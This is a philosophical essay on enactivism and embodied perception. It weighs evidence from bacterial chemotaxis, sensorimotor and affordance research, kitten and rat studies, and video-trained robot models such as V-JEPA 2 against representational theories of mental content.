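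Suppose a type of cell dies when its energy store falls below 10 units. One such cell has 50 units and is losing 5 a minute, so it will die in eight minutes if nothing changes. Another has 50 units and is gaining 5 a minute. Both are alive and producing themselves, so by the standard of autopoiesis neither is doing better than the other. An observer can see that the first cell is in danger, but the danger has no significance for the cell itself unless it can detect that it is approaching the limit and respond. Di Paolo called this ability adaptivity. An adaptive system can, at least in some circumstances, distinguish tendencies that take it towards its limits from those that take it away, and act to reverse the dangerous ones.

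Thompson accepted the correction, partly because chemists have made small bubbles of membrane that produce more of their own membrane and repair breaks in it. These bubbles are autopoietic in a minimal sense, but they have no metabolism and cannot adjust to their surroundings as a bacterium can.

Adaptivity may not complete the argument. In an extended abstract on enactive accounts of value, Barrett objects that it clarifies the link between an organism's making itself and its making sense of things but leaves the nature of value ambiguous. Enactivists think that a system has something at stake when it regulates its own continued production. A thermostat does not meet this condition because it regulates a room's temperature but does not produce itself, and neither does the block in the Game of Life, which maintains itself but regulates nothing. The condition plausibly captures what organisms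 have and thermostats lack, but it does not yet explain why the result is value and not just a more elaborate kind of regulation.

### Sugar as food

The enactivists' favourite example is a bacterium in a sugar solution. Many bacteria swim by rotating threads called flagella. When the flagella turn together, the cell runs in a roughly straight line, and when they lose coordination, it tumbles into a random new direction. The cell registers how the concentration of sucrose changes as it moves. It keeps running while the concentration rises. When the concentration falls, the cell tumbles until it happens on a direction in which the concentration rises again. It can travel a long distance towards areas with more sugar.

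Varela distinguishes the bacterium's environment from its world. A physicist can describe the environment, including the sugar gradient, the viscosity of the liquid and the beat of the flagella, without treating the cell as an individual. The bacterium's world also includes what Varela calls a "surplus of signification", because sucrose is food only when a metabolism uses it to keep a cell going. This is a simple case of sense-making, which Thompson divides into three aspects: the bacterium is open to its surroundings, finds them attractive or repellent, and moves accordingly.

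Sense-making involves selective dependence, since bacteria of this sort detect about fifty chemicals and cannot detect countless others. If the bacterium's internal signal has content at all, that content is egocentric, because it concerns whether conditions are improving along the cell's own path, not where the sugar is on a map.

The example also shows constitutive dependence, but only for the sugar's significance. Being food is a relation between a molecule and a metabolism, much as being an obstacle is a relation between stairs and a traveller. If every organism that could digest sucrose died out, sucrose would no longer be food for anything, but its chemical structure would be unchanged. Varela agrees that the bacterium's world builds on physical regularities, such as sucrose's ability to form gradients and cross a membrane.

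The example simplifies how real bacteria behave. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *Escherichia coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot metabolise, and is not attracted to others that it metabolises extensively. Most biologists concluded that its receptors respond to the chemical itself and not to what the chemical does for the cell. If significance comes from metabolism alone, an attractant the cell cannot metabolise has no significance, yet the cell approaches it as it approaches food.

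Other bacteria fit the enactive account better. *Azospirillum brasilense*, for instance, is not attracted to chemicals that resemble its food if it cannot metabolise them. When experimenters stop it from metabolising one attractant, it no longer swims towards that chemical but still swims towards others. Later work found signs that metabolism also influences how *E. coli* swims.

### A simulated bacterium without sensors

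Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, tested whether metabolism could steer a cell that had no sensors. Each simulated cell contains a catalyst that makes more of itself from sources of material and energy. The catalyst also decays, so a cell without resources gradually loses it. At every step, the probability that the cell tumbles is proportional to the amount of catalyst inside it. A well-fed cell therefore tumbles so often that it stays roughly in place, while a starving cell wanders until it finds something it can use.

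In most of their experiments, they spread 100 cells evenly over a square area and changed which chemicals were present and where.

| What they placed in the area | What the cells did |
|---|---|
| A single patch of food | Gathered at the patch |
| The same patch, with a different food spread evenly everywhere | Mostly failed to gather at the patch, because they could feed where they were |
| Two patches of different foods, and halfway through a chemical that made one food unusable | Gathered at both patches, then left the one they could no longer use |
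| Food everywhere, and halfway through a patch of poison | Moved away from the poison |
| A patch that cells could use only after absorbing an ingredient found in a strip on the other side | Gathered at the patch only if they had already passed through the strip |
| Two necessary ingredients that increased in perpendicular directions, and a patch of poison | Gathered where the combination allowed their metabolism to run well, not where either ingredient was most concentrated |

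The first four results match patterns that biologists have seen in real bacteria. The strip experiment is the most useful for the enactive argument. Two cells could be in the same place, surrounded by the same chemicals, and only one of them would stay, because of what it had absorbed earlier. Egbert and colleagues conclude that being an attractant or a repellent is a relational property of a compound, which depends on the state of the cell's metabolism.

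They present the model as a proof of concept. They set its chemical constants by hand, partly to produce the behaviour they were interested in, and say someone still needs to check how far the results depend on those choices. In the model, the cells never use up their food and spend no energy on swimming.

A more serious limitation for enactivists is that the cells don't make their own membranes, so they are not autopoietic. Egbert and colleagues also note that the cells could find food even if the catalyst did not produce more of itself. A much simpler reaction, whose product made the cell tumble, would have produced most of the same behavior. The model supports the claim that a chemical's significance can depend on a cell's needs, but it doesn't show that those needs have to come from self-production.

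In a later model, described in *Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Egbert, 2013), simple cells that responded only to their own metabolism failed to prolong their survival in some situations, and cells that responded only to their environment failed in others. A simple switching mechanism was enough to combine the two responses. A purely metabolic response presumably comes too late in some cases, since it begins only after a chemical has affected the cell. Even a creature that cares only about its own survival may therefore do better by keeping track of things outside it.

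### Caring about more than survival

People do things that don't help them stay alive, such as smoking, going on hunger strike and planning for what will happen after they die. This is a difficulty for the view that staying alive gives surroundings their significance, and even the tick raises it. After her one meal of blood, she drops to the ground, lays her eggs and dies. If anything matters to a tick, blood does, but it matters because of her eggs, and Varela held that reproduction is not part of the minimal logic of life.

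Enactivists respond by widening the class of systems whose continuation matters. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *Enactive approach*, describe the main developments as extensions of autopoiesis, and perhaps departures from it. They use the broader concept of autonomy, which applies to any network of precarious processes that sustain one another. A habit may be autonomous. Smoking relieves a craving that earlier smoking produced, but it also sustains that craving, so a cigarette can be good for the habit while it is bad for the smoker. Thompson likewise suggests that a person who loses a relationship may stop flourishing.

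This reply accounts for many of the awkward cases, but it weakens the original explanation, in which the bacterium's metabolism was supposed to explain why sugar was good for it. If habits and relationships have their own norms, enactivists have to say which of these norms are the smoker's, and staying alive no longer settles the question. The reply also doesn't obviously help with the tick, since her meal doesn't sustain her or any of her habits for long. A more natural explanation is that ticks that fed before laying eggs left more descendants, but this appeals to natural selection rather than to the individual's efforts to maintain itself.

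### Significance without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who call themselves radical enactivists, accept that minds begin in bodily activity but deny that such activity is enough for content. *Bringing forth a world, literally* (Rolla and Figueiredo, 2021) summarises their argument, which Hutto and Myin call the Hard Problem of Content. Brain activity reliably covaries with things outside the brain, as tree rings covary with a tree's age, but covariation alone doesn't give a state conditions for accuracy. Hutto and Myin see no way to get from covariation to accuracy conditions using only what the natural sciences provide. They conclude that the most basic minds respond to things without representing them, and that content arrives with language and the social practices around it.

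Their argument seems right about the bacterium. *E. coli* gains nothing by swimming towards a chemical it cannot digest, but this failure need not be a false representation. A key that doesn't fit a lock also fails without misrepresenting the lock. Sense-making shows how surroundings can be good or bad for a creature, but that isn't enough for representation.

Thompson can accept most of this. He and his co-authors proposed enaction as an alternative to representation, so their view never required bacteria to have representational content. In *Mind in Life* (2007) he described life as autopoiesis plus cognition, but in 2011 he wrote that cognition is only one kind of sense-making, and that a single-celled organism is not cognitive if being cognitive means being directed at objects. *Could all life be sentient* also distinguishes responding to a stimulus from being able to feel.

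The disagreement is therefore mostly about where content begins, and Hutto and Myin may put it too late. If an infant who cannot yet speak watches someone hide a toy and then looks for it behind the wrong screen, she seems to have got something wrong. Defenders of teleosemantics also argue that there is more in nature than covariation, because a state can have the function of tracking something and fail to track it.

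### Whether organisms make their worlds

The phrase "bringing forth a world" sounds like idealism, the view that reality depends on minds. Even Thompson worried about this when he and Varela were writing together in the late 1980s. When Varela wrote in their drafts that an organism enacts its world, Thompson would change the sentence to say that the coupling of organism and environment enacts it. Varela was happy with the changes, but Thompson later admitted that they did not resolve the problem. Hutto, another enactivist, called a version of enactivism that emphasises social practices "a solipsistic version of mind-dependent idealism". Weichold and Rucińska replied in *Praxeological Enactivism vs. Radical Enactivism* (2022) that this version takes the same middle way between realism and idealism as *The Embodied Mind*.

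Rolla and Figueiredo explain why such a middle way is hard to find. If an organism's activity produces the world it perceives, enactivism is a form of idealism. If its activity only gives it access to some features of a world that was already there, enactivists agree with the realists they set out to oppose, since few cognitive scientists would deny that what an animal perceives depends on its senses.

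Their own solution is to take the phrase literally. Organisms physically change their surroundings, as beavers and termites do, and their descendants inherit the results. Biologists call this niche construction. This reading requires an independent physical reality for the organisms to change, so it is not idealism.

A beaver makes a dam much as a carpenter makes a table. The dam will hold back water after the beaver has gone, so it depends on the beaver for its origin but not constitutively. *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds* (Thompson, 2025) cites Konrad Werner's argument that the parts, boundaries and location of a niche depend constitutively on what organisms do. That may be true of the niche as a niche, just as sucrose is food only for something that can eat it, but it is not true of the mud and branches. Crippen (2024) finds a more modest position in the American philosopher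 John Dewey, who also thought that creatures bring forth their worlds by changing their surroundings, but did not think this ruled out realism.

Thompson's main defence is that by "world" he means the setting in which things show up for a creature as meaningful, some in the foreground and others in the background, rather than the universe that physicists describe. He grants that nature contains this world, but adds that we can understand nature only within it. On this reading the charge of idealism largely fails, because how things show up for a creature obviously depends on the creature.

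Thompson goes further and rejects the distinction many philosophers draw between colour, which they think depends on perceivers, and shape, which they think does not. Drawing on the theory that perceiving depends on a practical grasp of how sensations change with movement, he argues that a perceiver's activity helps to constitute the shapes and boundaries in its world. This is plausible for the way a perceiver divides up a scene, but much less plausible for the shapes of things. Many bacteria are rod-shaped, and their shape affected how they moved through water long before any animal could see it. An enactivist can answer that only creatures with a world like ours can describe bacteria as rods, but it doesn't follow that the bacteria's shape depends on anyone who describes it.

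He also argues that the main alternative undermines itself. Some neuroscientists hold that people never experience the world directly, but only a model that their brains produce. But people know about brains by perceiving them, so by the same reasoning the brain is part of the model, and nothing is left to produce it. This is a good argument against the claim that we perceive only our own representations, but not against the claim that we perceive the world by means of them, as a passenger uses an Underground map to learn about the stations.

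### Absent and abstract subjects

A bacterium responds only to chemicals that reach it, while people can think about dinosaurs, next year's rent and the largest prime number below a million, none of which can act on them. Enactivists need to explain how the first ability develops into the second, because they hold that life and mind are deeply continuous. In *Mind in Life or Life in Mind?*, Wheeler (2011) quotes Thompson's statement of this thesis, that life and mind "share a set of basic organizational principles", which mind has in an enriched form.

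Jonas saw the beginnings of an answer in hunger. An organism that needs food already has a relation to something it lacks, and to a near future in which it may or may not find it. To explain human thought, Thompson adds emotion, the experience of time, and the ways people make sense of things together. He follows the mathematician Henri Poincaré in holding that people first learn their way around space through regular connections between movement and sensation, and that this makes abstract geometry possible. Hutto and Myin rely on language and social practice to explain human thought.

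These proposals may well explain how someone becomes able to think about remote and abstract things, but they explain much less about what makes those thoughts true. The largest prime below a million is 999,983. Someone who answers 999,979 has made a mistake, even though it threatens nobody's survival, and a creature with a completely different body would be making the same mistake if it gave that answer. To explain why it is a mistake, enactivists have to appeal to something other than viability, such as the rules of a shared practice of calculation, which give everyone the same answer whatever their needs.

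## Perceiving through action: sensorimotor skills, affordances and the evidence

Enactivists start from a creature's need to stay alive, while two related accounts focus more on what the body contributes to perception. The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë hold that to perceive is to know in practice how sensory input changes with movement. The psychologist James Gibson held that animals perceive what their surroundings allow them to do. Both claims are easier to test than the argument about survival, because experimenters can stop an animal from walking or train a machine on video of things it has never touched.

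### Knowing how things would look

O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, imagine engineers steering an underwater vessel by remote control around the wreck of the Titanic. A sea monster has mixed up the cables, so nobody knows which dial belongs to which sensor or which lever drives which motor. The engineers can still work out the connections by moving the levers and watching how the dials change.

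O'Regan and Noë think the brain is in a similar position. In their view, vision differs from hearing because different rules connect movements with changes in input, not because the nerve signals from the eye are visual in themselves. They call these rules sensorimotor contingencies. When a person walks forward, the image on her retina expands, and when she blinks, it goes blank. Blinking doesn't change what she hears, but turning her head changes the delay between a sound's arrival at one ear and the other.

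The way an object's image changes with movement depends on the object's shape. A coin projects a circle onto the eye when it faces the viewer and an ellipse when it tilts. One patient who gained his sight after being blind from birth was surprised by how much a round coin's appearance changed as it turned. O'Regan and Noë propose that the visual quality of shape is the set of all the distortions that a shape would undergo if it or the viewer moved.

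Their clearest example is a straight line, which they assume for simplicity to be infinitely long. If the eye moves along the line, every receptor that was on the line's image stays on it, so the stimulation doesn't change. In symbols, let L be the line, L + t the same line shifted along its own length, and f whatever code the eye and brain use. Then L + t = L, so f(L + t) = f(L). This holds for any f, even if someone has scrambled the optic nerve. (A blank wall also leaves the input unchanged, but it does so for movements in every direction.)

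In the example, a perceiver has to move to find out that the line is straight, but its straightness is a property of the line and is the same for every code. This counts against Thompson's argument, which drew on this theory, that perceivers help to constitute the shapes in their world.

O'Regan and Noë also say that the outside world serves as its own representation, so the brain does not need a detailed internal copy. This is plausible for details that a person can check with a glance. But on their account the brain still extracts laws from how shapes distort, and these laws code the shape. Someone who applies the wrong law to a coin will wrongly expect its visible outline to stay round as it turns. O'Regan and Noë could reply that mastery of the laws is a skill, like riding a bicycle, but this skill produces expectations about particular objects, and those expectations can be wrong, which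 is enough for representation in the sense used here.

### What the surroundings allow

Gibson set out his theory of affordances most fully in *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979). An affordance is an action that the surroundings make possible for a creature with a given body and skills. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, describe affordances as emerging through interaction with the world. Gibson was more of a realist, because he thought that a postbox affords posting a letter even when nobody has one to post, and that the light reaching an animal carries enough information to specify what the animal can do.

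A staircase shows how these ideas differ. The way its edges spread apart in a woman's view as she walks towards it is a sensorimotor contingency. Her toddler would see much the same change from the same eye height, but the staircase affords climbing only to her. If the building is on fire, the stairs also matter to her survival, and enactivists call finding this kind of significance sense-making. The affordance doesn't depend on the fire, because she could climb the stairs even if she had no reason to.

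William Warren tested Gibson's idea in *Perceiving Affordances* (1984), a study of stair climbing. He showed short and tall men slides of staircases and asked whether they could climb them without using their hands or knees. Both groups put the limit at a riser height of about 0.88 times their leg length, as a mechanical model of the body predicted. That is 70 cm for someone with 80 cm legs and 84 cm for someone with 95 cm legs. Warren then measured how much energy people used on an adjustable stair machine. They used the least when the risers were about 0.26 times their leg length, or 21 cm and 25 cm for the same two leg lengths. When he asked people which staircases looked easiest to climb, they chose ones with risers close to that ratio.

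The results show that people can judge steps accurately in proportion to their own bodies, so these judgements have egocentric content. They don't establish Gibson's view that people see climbability directly, because the men might have estimated each step's height and compared it with what they knew about their legs. The results also support constitutive dependence only for the affordance itself. A third person can measure the ratio of a riser to a leg with a tape, which is how Warren could tell that the judgements were accurate.

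In 1987 Leonard Mark had people stand on blocks 10 cm high and judge the highest seat they could sit on. They made errors at first but improved with further attempts, although they never practised sitting down. Mark and his colleagues later found that people who couldn't move freely while looking did not improve in this way. People may therefore need to move to keep their judgements in line with their bodies, even if they don't need to perform the action they are judging.

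### The kittens in the carousel

The best-known evidence that perception depends on action comes from an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They raised kittens in the dark, then put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten could walk around, and a system of bars passed its movements on to the other, which rode in a small gondola that kept it from walking. Both kittens saw much the same things, but only the first could change what it saw by walking.

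Held and Hein then placed each kitten on a narrow bridge over a sheet of glass, with a shallow drop under the glass on one side and a deep one on the other. The active kittens stepped down on the shallow side in all twelve of their trials. The passive kittens chose the deep side about as often as the shallow one.

Hein and his colleagues (1970) tested whether the passive kittens had failed because they were timid or sluggish. They gave each kitten both kinds of experience, one for each eye. The kitten used one eye while it walked and the other while the apparatus carried it. It later avoided the drop when it used the eye it had walked with, but not when it used the other. Timidity or sluggishness cannot explain this difference between the eyes.

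Held's group found something similar in people who wore prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. The wearers learned to correct for the shift when they walked, but not when an experimenter pushed them in a wheelchair. Controlling the wheelchair themselves didn't help either, so it seems people have to practise the kind of movement they need to correct.

Other laboratories had trouble repeating these results. Some found that people adapted to prisms equally well whether they moved themselves or someone else moved them, and a few found adaptation without any movement. In 1988 Richard Walk and his colleagues asked whether the passive kittens had just paid less attention. They raced toy cars round a track to hold the attention of kittens that couldn't walk. These kittens later distinguished the deep side from the shallow side, while kittens that had spent a similar time in the light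 with little to watch did not.

Walk's study shows that a kitten can learn to see depth without walking, but not that a completely motionless animal could, since his kittens could still move their heads. And even if Held and Hein were right, their result concerns how kittens acquire a skill. A trainee pilot may need a simulator to learn to fly, but the simulator is not part of flying the plane. O'Regan and Noë make the stronger claim that seeing consists in mastery of the contingencies, which the carousel cannot establish. The test also assumes that the drop is there for both kittens, since the passive ones count as failing only because they don't detect it.

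### An agent that looks by moving

Researchers can examine every part of a perceiver in a computer model. Beer's *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003) analyses a simulated agent that catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds. The agent can move only left and right. Its eye consists of seven rays spread over 30 degrees, each of which measures the distance to an object along its line. The rays feed seven sensory neurons, which connect through five others to two motor neurons.

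Beer used an evolutionary algorithm instead of programming a strategy. The algorithm varied the connection strengths and other settings, scored each variant by how close it ended up to circles and how far from diamonds, and kept the best ones. Seven of 14 runs produced agents that scored above 90 per cent. The best agent scored 99.83 per cent on the 24 starting positions used in its evolution and 97.08 per cent on 10,000 random ones.

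This agent first moves until the object is in the middle of its view, then scans back and forth across it. If the object is a circle, the scans get narrower until the agent sits underneath it. If it is a diamond, the agent makes a large movement away. The agent always catches a diamond that starts exactly above it, because its body, its neurons and the scene are then all symmetrical, so nothing makes it move to one side.

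Beer thinks that results like this challenge the usual notion of representation, because the agent's behaviour arises from the interaction of its network, its body and the object. The classification "diamond" need not be found in any single neuron or at any single moment. This is a fair description of the agent, but an agent with a different network could probably tell a diamond from a circle without moving, because the diamond's point and the circle's curve give different patterns of distances even from one spot. The model shows that active perception is a good way to solve the task, but not whether the task requires it.

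It also separates perceiving through action from the argument about survival. The agent has no metabolism, and nothing happens to it if it catches a diamond. Any standard that makes the catch a mistake comes from the task Beer selected the agent to perform.

### Maps that action calibrates

Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) make a similar case from neuroscience in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*. They argue that animals acquire their world models by interacting with their surroundings.

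Pezzulo and colleagues' simplest example is the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has fewer than 400 neurons. They used a recording of 109 neurons in a worm that experimenters had fixed in place in a tiny chamber. Although the worm could not move, its neural activity cycled through distinct patterns for crawling forward, slowing down, three kinds of reversing and two kinds of turn, which the experimenters had identified by comparison with freely moving worms. Pezzulo and colleagues conclude that the worm has a minimal model that mainly represents its own movements and very little of the outside world.

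The recording is good evidence that the worm's nervous system is organised around movement. It is weaker evidence that action calibrates the system, because the patterns appeared without movement or feedback. It is also unclear whether the patterns represent anything. They may help produce movement without representing it, just as the pins on a music box's cylinder produce a tune without describing it.

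Navigation in mammals supports the argument better. Each of a rat's place cells fires mostly when the rat is in a particular location, while each of its grid cells fires at many locations arranged in a regular hexagonal pattern. Grid-cell activity and some sequences of place-cell activity can appear before the animal has explored anything. Pezzulo and colleagues infer that much of the system exists in advance and that action then aligns it with the world.

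Part of this alignment is path integration, in which an animal keeps track of its position by adding up its own movements. If a rat walks 3 metres east and 4 metres north, its starting point is √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres away, to the southwest. Small errors add up, so the rat also needs feedback from landmarks.

Information about a rat's own movements is egocentric, but it helps the rat build a map of places. In an open enclosure, a typical place cell fires when the rat is in a particular place, whichever way it is facing. Action may therefore let an animal free itself from its present viewpoint, which is roughly what Nagel thought objectivity required.

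Pezzulo and colleagues contrast this with current AI training, which they call largely passive because people select the data instead of the system gathering it. But they concede that active and passive learning may lead to similar representations in some domains, such as space, and that nobody yet knows which features of biological learning are essential.

### Machines that learn mostly by watching

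A family of video models from Meta provides a direct test. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a network on over a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and had the network predict the embeddings of the missing parts, not their pixels. The network could therefore learn where a moving object was going without predicting the position of every leaf on a tree. This stage included no actions, and according to the paper, the resulting predictions "do not directly take into account the causal effect of actions".

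They then froze this network and trained a second one, V-JEPA 2-AC, on under 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. The recordings paired each video frame with the arm's position and its next movement, so the second network could learn to predict how a given movement would change the embedding of the scene. The first network had trained on about 16,000 hours of video for every hour of action data used to train the second.

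To control an arm, the system receives a picture of the goal. It samples 800 possible movements, predicts where each would lead, and scores each one by

distance = ‖predicted embedding − embedding of the goal picture‖₁

which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. It keeps the best candidates, samples new movements around them, and repeats this ten times. The arm makes the chosen movement, then the system looks again and makes a new plan. Each movement takes about 16 seconds to plan.

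Assran and colleagues tried the system in two laboratories absent from its training data. It always moved the arm to the right place. It grasped a cup in 65 per cent of trials, while Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot movements, did so in 15 per cent.

Its 2026 successors changed both stages. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) improved how the network learns from images and video, with a reported gain of 20 percentage points in grasping with a real robot. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) kept that network frozen and trained much larger predictors on top of it. They were trained on 6,692 hours of recorded robot action, about 108 times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC had. This amounts to 15,022 hours of video when cameras filming the same scene are counted separately.

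| | V-JEPA 2-AC | RoboJEPA, largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by watching | Over 1 million hours of internet video | Uses the V-JEPA 2.1 network, trained on images and video |
| Action data | Under 62 hours, one kind of arm | 6,692 hours, 12 kinds of robot |
| Pictures given for pick-and-place | The goal and two intermediate stages | The goal only |
| Success at grasping | 65% (cup), 25% (box) | 67% |
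| Success at pick-and-place | 80% (cup), 65% (box) | 27% |

RoboJEPA had to work out the intermediate stages itself, so its lower pick-and-place score does not mean that it is worse. It also lifted objects in half of its trials.

The watching stage contributes to control. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), at Apple, trained a video network by a different method, and robots using it succeeded 89 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for robots using V-JEPA 2's network. Zholus and colleagues also found that their predictors improved steadily with scale when built on V-JEPA 2.1, but not when built on V-JEPA 2.

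One weakness of V-JEPA 2-AC shows that a model can learn a lot about how scenes change by watching and still lack a way to tie those changes to a particular body. The model has to infer from the camera image which way the robot's arm will move in response to a command such as "10 cm to the left". If the robot's base is out of view, the image doesn't contain enough information to determine the direction. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand to find one that worked.

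### Predicting a pattern and changing it

In the 2024 letter *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson argue that prediction alone can never give a system an understanding of causes. They ask the reader to imagine coloured lights on a wall that go green, yellow, red in a repeating sequence. Anyone can predict that green comes after red without knowing that the lights come from a traffic light outside, or what would make them stop. Their argument was about language models, and Rafiee and Sutton extend the example to models that generate video.

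The logic is sound for a pattern that nobody disturbs. Suppose one hypothesis is that a traffic light is shining through the window, and another is that a projector is playing a loop. Both predict green after red with certainty, so watching the sequence cannot distinguish them. They differ only in what they predict would happen if someone drew the curtain. Statisticians write P(y | x) for the probability of y when one observes x, and P(y | do(x)) for its probability when someone brings x about. Two hypotheses can assign the same probabilities of the first kind but different probabilities of the second.

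However, a person who watches somebody else draw the curtain learns as much as the person who draws it, provided that nothing else both moved the curtain and switched off the lights. People who act for themselves can rule out such a common cause more easily because they choose when to act, but observers can sometimes rule it out too. Goddu and colleagues themselves say that children's understanding of causes develops from experience of their own and others' actions. Internet video is full of people opening, pushing and dropping things, so watching it is quite unlike watching lights on a wall.

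The robot results fit this more moderate view. The first stage of V-JEPA 2 could not control anything, because nothing in it connected changes in the scene with commands. A small amount of action data, recorded while people operated a robot arm by remote control, supplied that connection. Like the kitten in the gondola, the model did not produce the movements it learned from, although it did receive the motor commands along with the view. It still learned enough to pick up a cup.

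Zholus and colleagues ran a test close to what Goddu and colleagues ask for. In a simulated kitchen, a robot had to push an object towards a target. The goal picture showed the arm in its starting position and only the object moved, so matching the arm to the picture would achieve nothing. The robot had to lower its arm, push the object and raise the arm again. No model succeeded until its training had used about 10²² arithmetic operations, roughly a hundred times as many as models needed to learn to move the arm to a given position. Beyond that point, models of several sizes succeeded.

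A system that passes this test can predict what would change the scene and uses that prediction to choose an action, which is more than continuing a pattern. Its causal understanding is still narrow, because it covers only the movements and objects in its training data, and nothing in the test suggests that the system could work out why a traffic light had broken. Goddu and colleagues separately object that a model is a tool, like a map or an abacus, and that only its makers and users know anything. No robot result could answer this objection, because if it is right, it applies to a machine however much the machine acts during training.

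### Still bodies and absent things

People can see well while sitting still, which seems to conflict with the idea that perceiving is something they do with their bodies. A person can even recognise a picture that appears for a tenth of a second, too briefly for her to move her eyes. O'Regan and Noë have a reasonable answer. They require knowledge of how the input would change with movement, and a person can have that knowledge while still, just as the men in Warren's study could judge a step without climbing it. But she must then retain the knowledge when her body is idle, which makes it look less like an activity and more like a lasting state that applies to movements she may never make.

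Embodied views have more difficulty explaining how we represent absent things. A person who remembers her childhood kitchen receives no input from it that her movements could change. The best embodied explanation comes from Pezzulo and colleagues, who think brains can detach the circuits that guide action and run them offline. When a rat rests, its place cells sometimes fire in sequences that correspond to routes elsewhere in a maze, and when it runs, the sequences can extend to places it has not yet reached. Researchers have linked these sequences to memory and planning.

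The same circuits also seem to handle things other than places. In one experiment, rats held down a lever while a tone changed in pitch, and released the lever when the tone reached a target pitch. Some of the cells that mark locations in a maze also fired at particular pitches. In another experiment, people learned how competent and how popular some fictional characters were, then made judgements about them. Brain scans of the region that contains grid cells showed a signal with the sixfold symmetry that a hexagonal grid would produce. These findings suggest that a system that evolved for navigation came to support more abstract tasks, but they don't show that thinking about popularity is a kind of movement.

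This explanation also restores much of the idea of internal representation that the more radical accounts were meant to remove. If a resting rat's brain runs through a route, the activity stands in for places that are not affecting the rat at the time. That activity can also be wrong. Suppose an experimenter blocks a corridor while the rat is asleep in another room, and the rat's place cells then run through the old route. If the rat uses that sequence to plan its next trip, it will set off for the blocked corridor.

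## Theories that keep representation but tie its content to use

A rat that heads for a blocked corridor has relied on a state that misrepresented the corridor. Many philosophers therefore keep representation, but hold that what a state represents depends on what the creature uses it for. Kathleen Akins's *Of Sensory Systems and the "Aboutness" of Mental States* (1996) gave them a reason to look at use, although Akins went further than most of them and doubted that the senses represent much at all.

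### How skin responds to heat and cold

Akins criticizes the assumption that the senses send the brain an undistorted report of the world. She finds three requirements in it, as van Westen explains in *The Philosophy of Temperature Perception* (2023). First, a signal should occur when, and only when, a particular stimulus is present. Second, the relations among signals should mirror the relations among stimuli. Third, a sense should neither exaggerate nor omit anything.

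Human skin seems to meet none of these requirements. It has separate receptors for warmth and cold. The steady firing rate of each kind follows a roughly bell-shaped curve as temperature rises, so two different temperatures can produce the same rate. The receptors also respond to change. Warm receptors fire in a burst when the skin warms and fire less when it cools, and in both cases they then settle at a new rate. Cold receptors do the reverse.

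The receptors are also unevenly spread. *Thermal touch* gives an estimate of about 7 cold spots and 0.24 warm spots per 100 square millimetres of forearm, or roughly 29 cold spots for every warm one. The proportions vary across the body, so the same object can feel different on different patches of skin. UC San Diego's course slides *What is Represented in the Brain?* describe someone who holds one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then puts both in tepid water. The tepid water feels colder to the hand that was in the warm water.

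Akins thinks this is a good design for a body, though it would be a poor one for a thermometer, because a body needs a warning when heat or cold is damaging it or soon will. She calls such a sense narcissistic because its signals concern how things affect the creature. She recommends that researchers ask what a sense is doing before they ask what it detects.

Her conclusion about representation is less clear. According to UC San Diego, she sometimes grants that even simple actions need "diverse representational schemes", but elsewhere calls sensory systems nonrepresentational. Her deeper concern is with beliefs. Many philosophers hoped to explain how a belief can be about the temperature of a room by saying that it gets its content from the senses. If the skin never indicated the temperature of anything, it would have no such content to pass on.

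Van Westen answers that Akins sets the standard too high. Few things in biology correlate perfectly, and a loose correlation still carries some information. The brain can also compare the activity of warm and cold receptors to decide which of two temperatures produced a given firing rate. Akins anticipated this reply and objected that the brain would need to know the ratio of warm to cold receptors at each spot. But a 2020 mouse experiment by Paricio-Montesinos and colleagues suggests a simpler method. Warming activates some nerve fibres and silences others, while cooling does not produce this pattern, so a mouse could tell warm from cool without any calculation.

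Van Westen thinks the bursts from the cold receptors give early warning, because skin that is cooling quickly may soon be dangerously cold. If that is their function, a burst can be a false alarm, as it is when the cooling stops a moment later. Akins's evidence against representation therefore fits a more modest conclusion. The thermal sense is selective, but it still has content. That content is egocentric because it concerns the creature's own skin, yet the temperature of the skin is a physical quantity that anyone can measure.

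### Dogs, horses and the function of a state

The idea of a false alarm depends on what the alarm is for. Theories that ignore purpose face Fodor's disjunction problem of how to count any cause of a state as an error, and they can't solve it by picking out whatever the state indicates most reliably. Landau and Keren use the example of a brain state that occurs when a person sees a dog, but also when she sees a horse in poor light. If dogs cause 90 of every 100 occurrences and horses cause the other 10, the state indicates a dog with a probability of 0.9, and a dog or a horse with a probability of 1. In general, for any state R and any two conditions A and B,

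P(A or B | R) ≥ P(A | R)

so adding another possible cause never weakens the correlation. A theory that chose the strongest correlation would therefore prefer "dog or horse" to "dog". The state also correlates with everything on the way from the dog to the brain, such as the pattern of light on her retina, and the theory has to explain why it represents the dog and not the light.

Teleosemantic theories answer these questions by appealing to function. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it is too diseased to do so, because earlier hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping blood. Similarly, if a state has the function of indicating dogs, it is in error when a horse triggers it.

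In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske argued that such functions come from learning. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, illustrates the idea with an animal that learns to reach to the right whenever a light comes on, because the light indicates a peanut on that side. The animal's internal response to the light carries other information too, such as that a bulb has power. But only the information about the peanut explains why the response came to control the animal's reaching, so only that information becomes the response's content. If the light later comes on when there is no peanut, the animal misrepresents its situation.

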